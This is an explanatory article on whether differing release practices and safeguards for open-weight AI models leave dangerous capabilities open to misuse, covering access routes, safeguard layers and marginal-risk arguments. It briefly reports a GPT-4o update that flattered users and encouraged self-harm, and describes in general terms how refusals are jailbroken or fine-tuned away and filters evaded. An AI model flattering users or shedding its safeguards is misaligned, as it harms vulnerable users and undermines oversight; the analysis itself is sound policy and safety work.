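# Do uneven deployment safeguards leave capable open-weight AI models open to misuse?

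## Open weights, API access and the safeguards each allows

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model is available only through services its developer controls, such as a chatbot or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight, while Anthropic's Claude is closed. Developers mostly decide for themselves how to release their models and what safeguards, meaning measures to prevent harmful use, to attach. People disagree about whether the differences between those decisions leave dangerous capabilities open to misuse. Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between safeguards that are built into the weights and copied with them, and safeguards that work only while whoever enforces them controls the computers running the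 model.

### What a release contains

The weights of a language model are a long list of numbers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has roughly 120 billion of them, which is what "120b" stands for. Training adjusts these numbers little by little, over trillions of fragments of text, until the model is good at predicting what comes next. The weights contain everything the model has learned, and the program that does the arithmetic is short by comparison, so a person with the file of weights and enough computing power has the whole working model. That person can also change how the model behaves by training it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning.

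People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, keeps it for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets this test, while Nvidia's Nemotron models meet it only partly because they come with much of their data but not all of it. Full releases are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, though a Swiss public consortium published the weights, data and training code of its national model. The distinction matters less for misuse, because running or altering a model requires only the weights. The missing data is mainly a problem for outsiders who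 want to check what a developer left out of the training.

A developer can also release a closed model's weights later but cannot undo a release, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. That framework is by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI products. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. A developer who regrets a release can still slow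 the spread by taking the files down, or publish a safer successor and hope that people switch, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but existing copies keep working.

### Three ways to reach a model

The first route is the developer's own service. Users send requests to computers that the developer runs or controls and receive answers, but not the weights. This is the only way to reach a closed model, and most developers of open-weight models offer it too.

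Once the weights are public, a second route opens, through an inference provider: a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access to them. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shows why a developer might welcome this. Three days after unveiling the model in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had outrun its computers, as Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported; the company planned to publish the weights within days, which would let other organisations host the model. The hosted route carries a lot of traffic. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, eight of the ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight, by Mozilla's count. So a good deal of open-weight use passes through a company that could, if it chose, filter and watch it. (How much goes on out of sight, on private machines, OpenRouter's figures cannot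 tell us.)

The remaining route is a private copy, which anyone can download from a platform such as Hugging Face and run on hardware they own or rent. For the largest models this takes serious computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues think the risk from modified frontier models is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But smaller models are not so far behind. On Mozilla's figures, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top of one widely used capability index, and the best that fits on a single graphics chip scores twenty-three below. One competent team can also remove a model's refusals and post the resulting "stripped model" for others to download, so those users don't need the skill to modify it themselves.

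Some options fall between open weights and API access. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the American developer Thinking Machines, describes hosted fine-tuning, in which customers train a model on their own data while the weights stay on the provider's machines. The company concedes that this allows more misuse than plain API access does. But the provider can still monitor customers and cut them off.

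A claim that a model is safe or unsafe needs to include how the model was accessed. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests models, examined Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own cloud servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that tests through Z.ai's API or another host might produce different results, especially tests of safeguards.

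### The safeguards, layer by layer

Developers combine several safeguards because each one lets some misuse through. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual layers and is fairly frank about their limits.

Data filtering is the earliest safeguard. The developer uses keyword lists and classifiers (models that sort text into categories) to remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. But this can also remove biology that is useful for vaccine design. A capable model may still assemble something dangerous from harmless parts, and a user can supply the missing material in a request or by fine-tuning. Filtering doesn't depend on a server, though, so the material is still missing from the model when its weights are released.

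Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that human or AI judges prefer. Its effects are also stored in the weights. The training changes the model's behaviour but leaves the underlying capability largely intact, so clever rewording (a "jailbreak") sometimes gets past it, and the owner of a private copy can train it away. Tamper resistance is how well a built-in safeguard withstands such attempts, and the evidence so far is that refusals have little of it.

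The other safeguards, commonly called access controls, require control of the service. Input and output filters are separate programs that check the request before the model processes it and the answer before the user receives it. They can block a reply, end a session or pass the case to a human reviewer. People get round them by splitting a task into innocent-looking steps or spreading it over several accounts. A developer can publish a filter with the weights, which the UK AI Security Institute thinks is worth doing to guard against accidents and unsophisticated users, but anyone running their own copy can switch it off.

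Monitoring means looking for patterns of misuse over time, often after the fact. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and August 2026 the company disrupted operations ranging from Russian espionage to fake dating apps, and the company says it used each case to strengthen its safeguards. The document also shows the limits of monitoring, describing a criminal group that stole a customer's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

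Identity checks limit who can use a model or its most sensitive functions, and bans remove users afterwards. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported that Anthropic banned the accounts behind several cases of worrying biological research. According to McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, those users had got past regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, so the checks had failed for some time. Withdrawal takes the model itself out of service, but it would have little effect if the weights were public. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that US officials allowed Anthropic's Mythos models a limited return after earlier restrictions.

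| Safeguard | Where it lives | Does it apply to a private copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Weights | Yes, though a user can supply the missing material |
| Refusal training | Weights | Yes, until someone removes it |
| Input and output filters | Software around the model | Only if the person running the copy keeps them on |
| Monitoring | Service | No |
| Identity checks | Service | No; a check at download does not cover copies passed on |
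| Bans | Service | No |
| Withdrawal | Service | No; removing the files only slows the spread |

A single model can move from restricted access to open weights. In August 2026 Z.ai judged its new GLM-5.3 so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it withheld the weights for about two weeks and gave access only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme, which the reporters Baptista and Chen compared to Anthropic's limited release of Mythos. The right-hand column of the table did not apply during those weeks. Z.ai then released the weights, having already acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

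### One request, three routes

Suppose someone wants a model to find a way into a hospital's network and write the code to exploit it.

On the developer's own service, almost every layer of safeguards can stop the request. An identity check may keep this person away from the strongest cyber functions. An input filter may catch the wording, the model may refuse, and an output filter may cut off the answer halfway. If all of these fail, the developer may still find the account when reviewing the logs, and can then ban it, tell the authorities and adjust the filters for the next attempt. Anthropic's cases show that a patient attacker with stolen credentials can still get through, but the attacker has to keep evading these safeguards to continue using the service.

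When an inference provider hosts a model as the developer published it, the developer's data filtering and refusal training still apply. The provider chooses any other safeguards. It may filter and log traffic as strictly as any developer or hardly at all, and the original developer sees none of that traffic. Someone banned by one provider can send the same request to the same model through another.

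On a private copy, the refusals trained into the model's weights are the only safeguard. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 under similar conditions, with no filters around it. The model refused most of thirty openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit with no stated ill intent. A request for help attacking a hospital might therefore fail if put bluntly and succeed if presented as research. CAISI treats such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since a private owner can also remove the refusals. If the model complies, only the hospital's own defences and the police could still stop the attack.

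### What "standardised" could mean

Calls for standardised safeguards run together at least four proposals, and a person could sensibly want one without the others.

One option is for all developers to use the same thresholds for dangerous capability. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-step process that many developers already follow. They test whether a model has crossed a threshold, and if it has, they add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Tse and colleagues note that a United Nations scientific panel argued in July 2026 that shared thresholds were urgently needed, and they add that nobody has yet specified thresholds for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues would count an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because a controlled service reduces some of the risk. Holding all developers to the same remaining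 risk would then require different capability thresholds for open and closed models.

Common tests are a more modest aim, but someone would have to decide what to test. In its safeguard tests, CAISI ran the American closed models with their filters on and the open-weight models without any, to match how people would use each if they hosted the open-weight models themselves. That seems reasonable, but it compares a whole service with a bare model. A standard for open weights might also require developers to test altered copies, as Thinking Machines did with its Inkling models before publishing them.

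Developers do not apply even simple safeguards consistently. Casper and colleagues describe leaving out data from websites with a lot of toxic or adult content as "common but not standardized". A common minimum consisting of filters and identity checks would not affect private copies, so any minimum meant to cover open weights has to apply before release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with a model's tier depending on its demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines favours a broadly similar approach, staged release, but says it has no complete standard and does not specify what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next.

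The lightest version is a common duty to publish results, which would still leave each developer free to release what it likes. Even this would change current practice. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities or safeguards, and Casper and colleagues complain that developers' documentation often omits how much data they filtered out.

### The links in the argument

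The worry about uneven safeguards depends on a chain of five claims all being true, so a reader can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion.

1. Developers' rules differ in ways that matter. If the strict and the lax end up holding back much the same models, the unevenness is mostly on paper.
2. Open-weight models are capable enough to be dangerous. On cyber tasks the UK AI Security Institute put the best of them four to seven months behind the closed frontier in mid-2026. A short lag is alarming only if the closed models of a few months earlier could already do serious damage.
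3. The safeguards in the weights do not last. Refusals look weak on this score, but data filtering might hold up better, and then some releases could be safe in spite of everything in the table's last column.
4. Availability raises harm. A person who misuses a downloaded model might have managed with existing tools, or with a closed model and a stolen key, and defenders can download the model too. What counts is the harm that the release adds.
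5. Common rules would change this. They would have to bind the developers who matter, in China as well as the United States, and they would have to take effect before release, because no rule can recall a file that thousands of people already have.

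## The case that dangerous capability is within anyone's reach

Some people argue that uneven safeguards leave dangerous capability open to misuse because, even if several companies guard their models well, attackers don't have to use those models. The outline below combines parts of the argument made by different writers.

1. At least one developer publishes the weights of a model capable enough to give real help with serious violence or a damaging cyberattack.
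2. Anyone can choose that model over a better-guarded one, so the most permissive capable developer sets what everyone can obtain.
3. Nobody can undo the release, even if the developer later sees that it was a mistake.
4. One skilled group can remove the model's refusals and share the result, so unskilled people get a stripped model without having to make one.
5. Nobody can watch what a person does with a private copy, so the usual chances to notice and stop misuse disappear.
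6. Some people want to cause serious harm and lack knowledge or skill that the model would supply.

If all six hold, dangerous capability is within reach of anyone who wants it, however careful the other developers are.

### How one release reaches everyone

Suppose nine developers keep their best models behind monitored services and a tenth publishes one that is nearly as good. Someone planning an attack can use the tenth developer's model, however cautious the other nine are. National rules have the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that open-weight models spread across borders and are hard for any single developer to control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a permissive release can also weaken stricter developers' products, because attackers may use an open-weight model to look for flaws in similar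 closed ones. Those flaws are harder to find from outside a monitored service.

Defenders of open weights mostly accept that a release is permanent. In an open letter against prohibiting open weights, Microsoft (2026) concedes that the original developer cannot control published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The disagreement is about what this permanence implies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that it makes every step a developer takes before release matter more.

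The case extends to people without technical skill because they can use stripped copies, whose safeguards someone else has already removed. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove a model's safeguards, but this only has to be done once, and copying the stripped model then takes almost no effort. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) describes people compressing and repackaging stripped models to run on consumer hardware, and argues that this redistribution keeps them in circulation.

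A simple model helps to show who gains. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how much a release adds to what each group could have obtained anyway. If a group finds substitutes at a rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), and the release adds that fraction of the model's usefulness. For sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminals, Commey's baseline rate is 0.95, so after one year a release adds about 39% of the model's usefulness. Opportunistic attackers have hardly any other route. Their rate is close to zero, and they gain almost all of it. (The rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and the same arithmetic shows large gains for defenders who lack access.)

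Commey also assumes that the safeguards shipped with an open-weight model still deter some opportunists, since only sophisticated users can remove them. But if an opportunist can download a copy from which someone else has already removed the safeguards, the only deterrent left is the trouble of finding that copy.

Private use makes misuse harder to stop and harder to learn from. Tse and colleagues warn that developers of open-weight models cannot trace a particular case of misuse back to its source, which also makes the harm harder to remedy. This limits what anyone can conclude from a lack of reported misuse. *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that widespread catastrophic misuse has not happened but says nobody should take that as evidence of safety. That seems too strong, at least for attacks too large to go unnoticed. The warning is reasonable for smaller crimes, where a downloaded model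 may leave no trace, though it means those who worry about misuse lack evidence too.

### What terrorists look for in a technology

None of this shows that dangerous people want such a model or would get much from it, and Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) are doubtful in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*. They start from the history of terrorists' tools, which have tended to be ordinary things put to new uses. In the 1970s, for example, the Provisional IRA used a cheap Swiss timer in its bombs that was made to remind motorists that their parking was about to expire.

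Clarke and Newman's 2007 list of what makes a technology attractive to terrorists includes being obtainable, uncomplicated, reliable and undetectable. A later list by Cronin adds cheap, mature and customisable, among other qualities. Glazzard and colleagues admit that nobody has tested either list empirically, but they use both to assess what a chatbot offers a terrorist. They conclude that it offers efficiency, because it can speed up propaganda and research on targets, most of which terrorists could already do. They found little evidence that it makes new kinds of attack possible. Al-Qaeda put significant resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons but has yet to demonstrate a serious operational capability. Glazzard and colleagues think this suggests that the hard part is the skill needed to make and deploy such weapons.

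Adam Hadley, who directs the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, agreed with nearly all of this in July 2026, but thought terrorists' preference for mundane tools was a reason to worry more about stripped models. If terrorists like tools that are accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt, Hadley argued, then a stripped model on private hardware comes close to their ideal. It also offers more privacy than any commercial chatbot, because no provider sees what the user is doing.

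This reply is partly right. Glazzard and colleagues suggest that fear of surveillance may help explain why terrorists have made so little use of AI, and a private copy of a model largely removes that fear. But they had already accepted that ordinary chatbots are easy to get and use. They mainly doubted how much the tools achieve, and a technology could suit terrorists perfectly without making them much more dangerous.

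"Cheap and simple" also conflicts somewhat with "capable". A small stripped model that runs on a laptop meets most of the criteria but is well behind the frontier. A stripped frontier model needs a lot of computing power, and Hadley grants that stripping the largest models has uncertain results and can make them perform worse. Hadley argues that size is only a logistical barrier. Someone with the means could host a stripped frontier model in a permissive country and sell access to everyone else. That would widen the model's reach, but customers would again be sending their plans to a stranger's computer and would lose some of the privacy that made the model attractive.

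Brian Fishman, who once led Facebook's work against terrorist groups, thinks even the smaller models are worrying. In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) points out that terrorists accept imprecise weapons and soft targets that an army would reject, so a model need not be the best to be useful to them. He expects open models to be "catnip for violent non-state actors". The article discloses his commercial interest as co-founder of a company that sells safety infrastructure to AI developers.

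The difference between making attackers more efficient and transforming what they can do may be smaller than it sounds. Hadley objects to picturing a single decisive answer that enables someone to build a device they otherwise could not. A model that corrects mistakes and calms doubts over months of conversation could still matter, especially for a person radicalising alone. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which is mostly on the sceptics' side, also expects a "cumulative rather than revolutionary" effect. Broekaert and Clarke, writing about the Islamic State, find that AI makes the likelier scenarios only moderately worse but add that small efficiencies can compound. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much small gains add up to, and records of real plots are better evidence on that than checklists are.

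The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack, whether cyber, biological or chemical, may occur.

### Reasoning from closed models

Prominent forecasts of AI risk say little about open models. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a post from February 2026, argues that this is because AI leaders reason from the closed models they know. Its main example is *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which never mentions open models. Amodei's defences against misuse include training the model to behave well, running classifiers over its output and keeping bad actors away from it. All of these assume that the developer still controls the weights. The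 post makes the same criticism of *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and others.

Kokotajlo had already given a reason for the omission, though he said he was not confident in it. A minor developer might publish a model in 2028 as good as the best of early 2027, but by then the leading powers would have vastly stronger systems. Those systems would probably catch a terrorist group building a weapon, and could limit the damage if they missed it.

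One of the post's objections to this is that it implies global surveillance, which few AI leaders are willing to advocate and no country could impose alone. The other objection, which is probably the crux, is that models that help with biological weapons are arriving now, before the protective superintelligences exist. A lag between open and closed models gives protection only if someone uses the lead to build defences that work before the capability becomes public.

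The charge of neglect now fits Amodei less well. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, he accepts that open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones. He gives biology as an example of attackers outpacing defenders, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. He still ranks misuse below the danger of authoritarian governments building the most powerful models, whether or not they publish them.

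Others deliberately set open models aside. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, danielms (2026) argues that the urgent danger is AI that improves itself, that current open-weight models cannot do this, and that the lead of closed frontier models is probably widening. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. The argument is about priorities, so a reader could accept all of it and still think that a model stripped of its safeguards might help someone commit a massacre.

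### How far they would go

People who agree about the danger disagree about the remedy. Hadley counts open models among the most valuable developments in the field and mainly wants them engineered so that nobody could remove a model's refusals without ruining the model. Stephen Casper, an MIT researcher, takes a similar view and asks the safety community to work on safeguards that hold up after release in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, subtitled "Wonderful, Terrible & Inevitable". Fishman would restrict how people use models but not how they train them, with criminal penalties for deliberately adapting a model for violence.

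*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes a harder line, arguing that it would be irresponsible to publish the weights of models able to create weapons of mass destruction. It cites Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, and argues that a similar group with AI guidance could do far more harm. Both sides think a lack of expertise held back groups like Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, but they disagree about whether a model can supply it. Hadley is fairly close to this position. He wants developers to try to remove the safeguards from their own models before release and publish the results. If they succeed and the model is highly capable, he thinks the right response may be a controlled release or no release. Amodei rejects a ban on open weights but wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says China would have to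 take part for this to work.

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that open-weight models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. Greenblatt still does not campaign against releasing them. The estimate is rough. An extra 0.1% chance each year of 30 million deaths comes to 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the total relies on Greenblatt's view that the added chance is somewhat higher than 0.1%, and perhaps on the possibility of something worse than COVID-19.

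Greenblatt nevertheless thinks such releases probably do more good than harm, because they help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and both reduce the chance of an AI takeover. This conclusion depends on how likely a takeover is (Greenblatt says roughly 30%) and on how much outside research helps. One commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models. Greenblatt would probably turn against open release once models could significantly speed up AI research.

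### The claim that carries most weight

The case depends mostly on the claim that once someone removes a model's safeguards and shares the copy, anyone can use it. There is little dispute that released weights can't be recalled or that people can run them privately. Without ready-made copies that lack safeguards, open weights would mainly empower people who could alter a model themselves. That would still be a danger, but the capability would not be available to just anyone.

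Stronger refusals might defeat the claim that dangerous capability is within anyone's reach. But Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make them hard to remove. When one group can remove them and share the result, removal has to be too hard for the most capable group willing to publish a stripped copy, not just for the average user.

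Data filtering looks more promising than refusal training because it limits the dangerous knowledge a model learns. *The Open-Weight Problem*, a biosecurity explainer, calls refusal training "behavioral, not epistemic", meaning that it changes how a model responds but not what it knows. But filtering suits some dangers better than others. Developers may be able to leave parts of virology out of the training data, but Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking skills, which overlap heavily with the skills needed for defence.

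The argument would also fail if a model stripped of its safeguards gave people little information they could not already find. Releasing the weights would then add hardly any harm, even if every claim about copying and secrecy were true. Defenders of open weights begin with this objection.

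## The case that open release adds little risk and helps defenders

People who defend open weights blame a release only for the harm it adds to what would have happened anyway. That addition is the release's marginal risk:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability, so it includes both a small chance of catastrophe and steady, low-level fraud. Marginal risk is negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

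The second term, the risk without open release, is harder to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) proposed comparing open models with either closed models or older technology. The choice matters because a model might add a lot to what a search engine offers but almost nothing to what a paid chatbot offers.

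### The six-step test

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a six-step test, adapted from how security specialists analyse threats. One case they worked through was the automated search for software flaws.

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case the attackers range from lone hackers to states.
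2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools for finding flaws, and they need only one flaw while defenders have to worry about all of them.
3. Establish the existing defences. Companies layer their protections, search their own code and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model.
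5. Ask how easily people could defend against any new risk. Defenders can use the same models, and they have better access to their own systems.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models won't dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

A February 2024 paper concluded that the marginal risk of open release was low. Open-weight models were far weaker then, so the assumptions in the last step of its analysis now need checking again.

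Kapoor and colleagues applied the same test to sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion. They found considerable marginal risk and no easy defence. People had long been able to make such images with Photoshop, but users could tune open image models to depict a particular person, and people with no expertise could then use the tuned models, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues thought it feasible to crack down on models tailored for this purpose, but not to stop the spread of the general models they are built on.

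They also applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from targeted scam emails to biological weapons, and judged six of them incomplete. They added that an incomplete study may still be right, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk. For example, one study had found that open models could give accurate information about pandemic pathogens. But the same information was on the internet, and two experiments in 2024 found that language models did not significantly improve access to it.

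This lack of evidence doesn't show that the risk is small, though defenders of open weights sometimes treat it as if it did. Casper and colleagues still call the added risk compared with closed models unclear.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that criminals attack hospital networks and that each successful attack costs $2 million. Every figure in this table is invented.

| Scenario | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Expected harm |
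|---|---|---|---|
| Developer releases nothing | 1,000 | 5% | $100 million |
| Developer offers the model through an API only | 1,000 | 5.5% | $110 million |
| Developer releases the weights and only attackers benefit | 1,100 | 6% | $132 million |
| Developer releases the weights and hospitals use them too | 1,100 | 4.5% | $99 million |

If only attackers benefit, the marginal risk of releasing the weights is $32 million a year compared with releasing nothing, and $22 million compared with offering an API. The release should be judged on these figures rather than the $132 million total, because most of that harm would have happened anyway.

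If hospitals use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses, the marginal risk compared with no release falls to minus $1 million. So two people who agree about what the attackers would do could still disagree about the release if only one of them expects hospitals to act quickly.

### The US government's view, then and now

In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions on open weights were warranted or that they never would be. NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* considered restricting weights, monitoring them while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It also acknowledged, in a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights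 in report to White House* (2024), that even with a perfect forecast of a model's performance, its marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify.

The US government still does not restrict American open-weight models, but it has also declined an opportunity to monitor them. In August 2026, the Trump administration told leading AI companies that it would not safety-test open-weight models, according to Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026). Its voluntary review covers closed American models with the strongest cyber abilities. Open-weight models might face review later if their capabilities increase sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The government can still download and test a model after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, but by then nobody can withhold the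 weights.

### What open weights are good for

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot decide whether to release a model, because it does not weigh the benefits.

Open weights let outside researchers audit a model for bugs and biases and check whether it behaves as its developer claims. Tse and colleagues point out that testers simulating attacks can use the same tools as real attackers, which makes their tests more realistic than probing a closed service.

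Some safety research also needs the weights, especially interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Even when an API is enough, companies regularly retire closed models, so other researchers can't repeat the experiment. Safeguards can also interfere with research. Kapoor and colleagues mention a team that wanted to simulate how people behave online, including toxic speech, which most closed services would have suppressed. But researchers need the training data as well as the weights to trace a bias back to its source.

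With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own machines and keep patients' records in the building. People can also adapt a model to a minority language that a large company has little reason to serve.

The argument about competition is more mixed. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so open weights let smaller firms build products they could not otherwise afford. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this would reduce a few companies' control over chips and computing, but they hope that customised models would make society less dependent on a single system and its flaws. Tse and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that many products could be built on a few open models and inherit the same flaw, with no one able to send a fix to all of them.

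Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. But the passage they cite is about models that are not capable enough to be dangerous. According to the report, even for those models the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. The passage gives much less support to releasing a frontier model.

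### Do defenders gain more than attackers?

Better cyber defence could make the marginal risk of open release negative. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can search the software they control for flaws before anyone else sees it. Saxe also thinks skilled attackers have less to gain, because they can already break into almost any organisation. Open weights also let a security team adapt the model and run it on its own systems during an attack, without relying on a closed provider.

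This is plausible for a large software company with a security team. It is less convincing for everyone else, because a model's ability to find a flaw doesn't mean anybody will fix it. Saxe's own list of what lets attackers into most networks includes out-of-date software with known flaws and accounts protected only by a password, both of which organisations could have dealt with long before they had AI.

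Much of Saxe's argument also supports wide access to monitored closed models instead of open weights. Saxe accepts that attackers avoid monitored services and can make open-weight models more useful to themselves than closed ones, which amounts to admitting that open weights carry some extra risk. Saxe still wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models, mainly so that democracies don't end up running their systems on models that China controls.

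Lambert, who also defends open models, wrote in autumn 2026 that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He argued that GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and that little had changed more than a month after its weights came out. A rush of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". In Lambert (2026), *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he largely stands by the claim but admits to being nervous, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for the expensive changes that software companies face. The disclosures could support either side, because they show that dangerous flaws are turning up quickly but also make it possible to fix them.

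### Moonshot's rule for Kimi K3.1 Pro

When Moonshot AI introduced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). Moonshot also removed hacking-related material from the training data, which lowered the model's score somewhat. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The company argues that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps people who audit old, neglected software (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

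OpenAI had made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes an attempt to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The modified model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model.

Maier objected that outsiders could not check Moonshot's comparison, which relied on an internal test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since supplied a partial check using cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing whether a model can carry out an attack. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the model level with a closed Anthropic model from June. On one small network Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos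 at hacking, UK tests find*. Neither completed the hardest range, which two newer OpenAI models had done. So K3.1 Pro does not seem to have extended the frontier, though on these tests it was level with a closed model several months old, not behind it. (The networks had no human defenders, so the results say less about attacks on real companies.)

The rule's bigger weakness is that it compares what models can do without considering which capabilities attackers can access. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5 and blocks dangerous requests, while Kimi K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks. Someone whom Anthropic shuts out could therefore gain a great deal from Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though it does not advance the frontier.

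### When small increases add up

Another problem with marginal risk, raised by the *International AI Safety Report*, is that several releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk but together add a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that expected harm starts at $100 million a year and each of ten releases raises it by 5%. The first adds $5 million and the tenth just under $8 million. A regulator who blocks only releases that add more than $10 million would approve all ten, and expected harm would reach about $163 million a year.

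This happens because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, compared with 33.3% for its predecessor K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro is therefore a large advance over K3 but adds nothing on this measure to what V4.1-Flash could already do. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, each could truthfully say that its own release made hardly any difference.

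Supporters of open weights can reply that protection accumulates too. Once a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, no later model can exploit that flaw. Closed models also keep improving, so holding back open weights would not keep the risk at its current level. This reply is reasonable for software that people update promptly, but it works less well for biology, where, as Amodei argued, defending against a virus could take years.

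The marginal test could, in principle, be fixed to count accumulated risk. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with hypothetical baselines, so an assessor could compare every release with the world on a fixed date and cap the total increase since then. With a cap of $30 million in the example above, the first five releases would pass and the sixth would not. But the sixth developer would complain, with some justification, that its model was hardly worse than the fifth. Someone would also have to track the total and have the power to enforce the cap, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework does not make developers coordinate.

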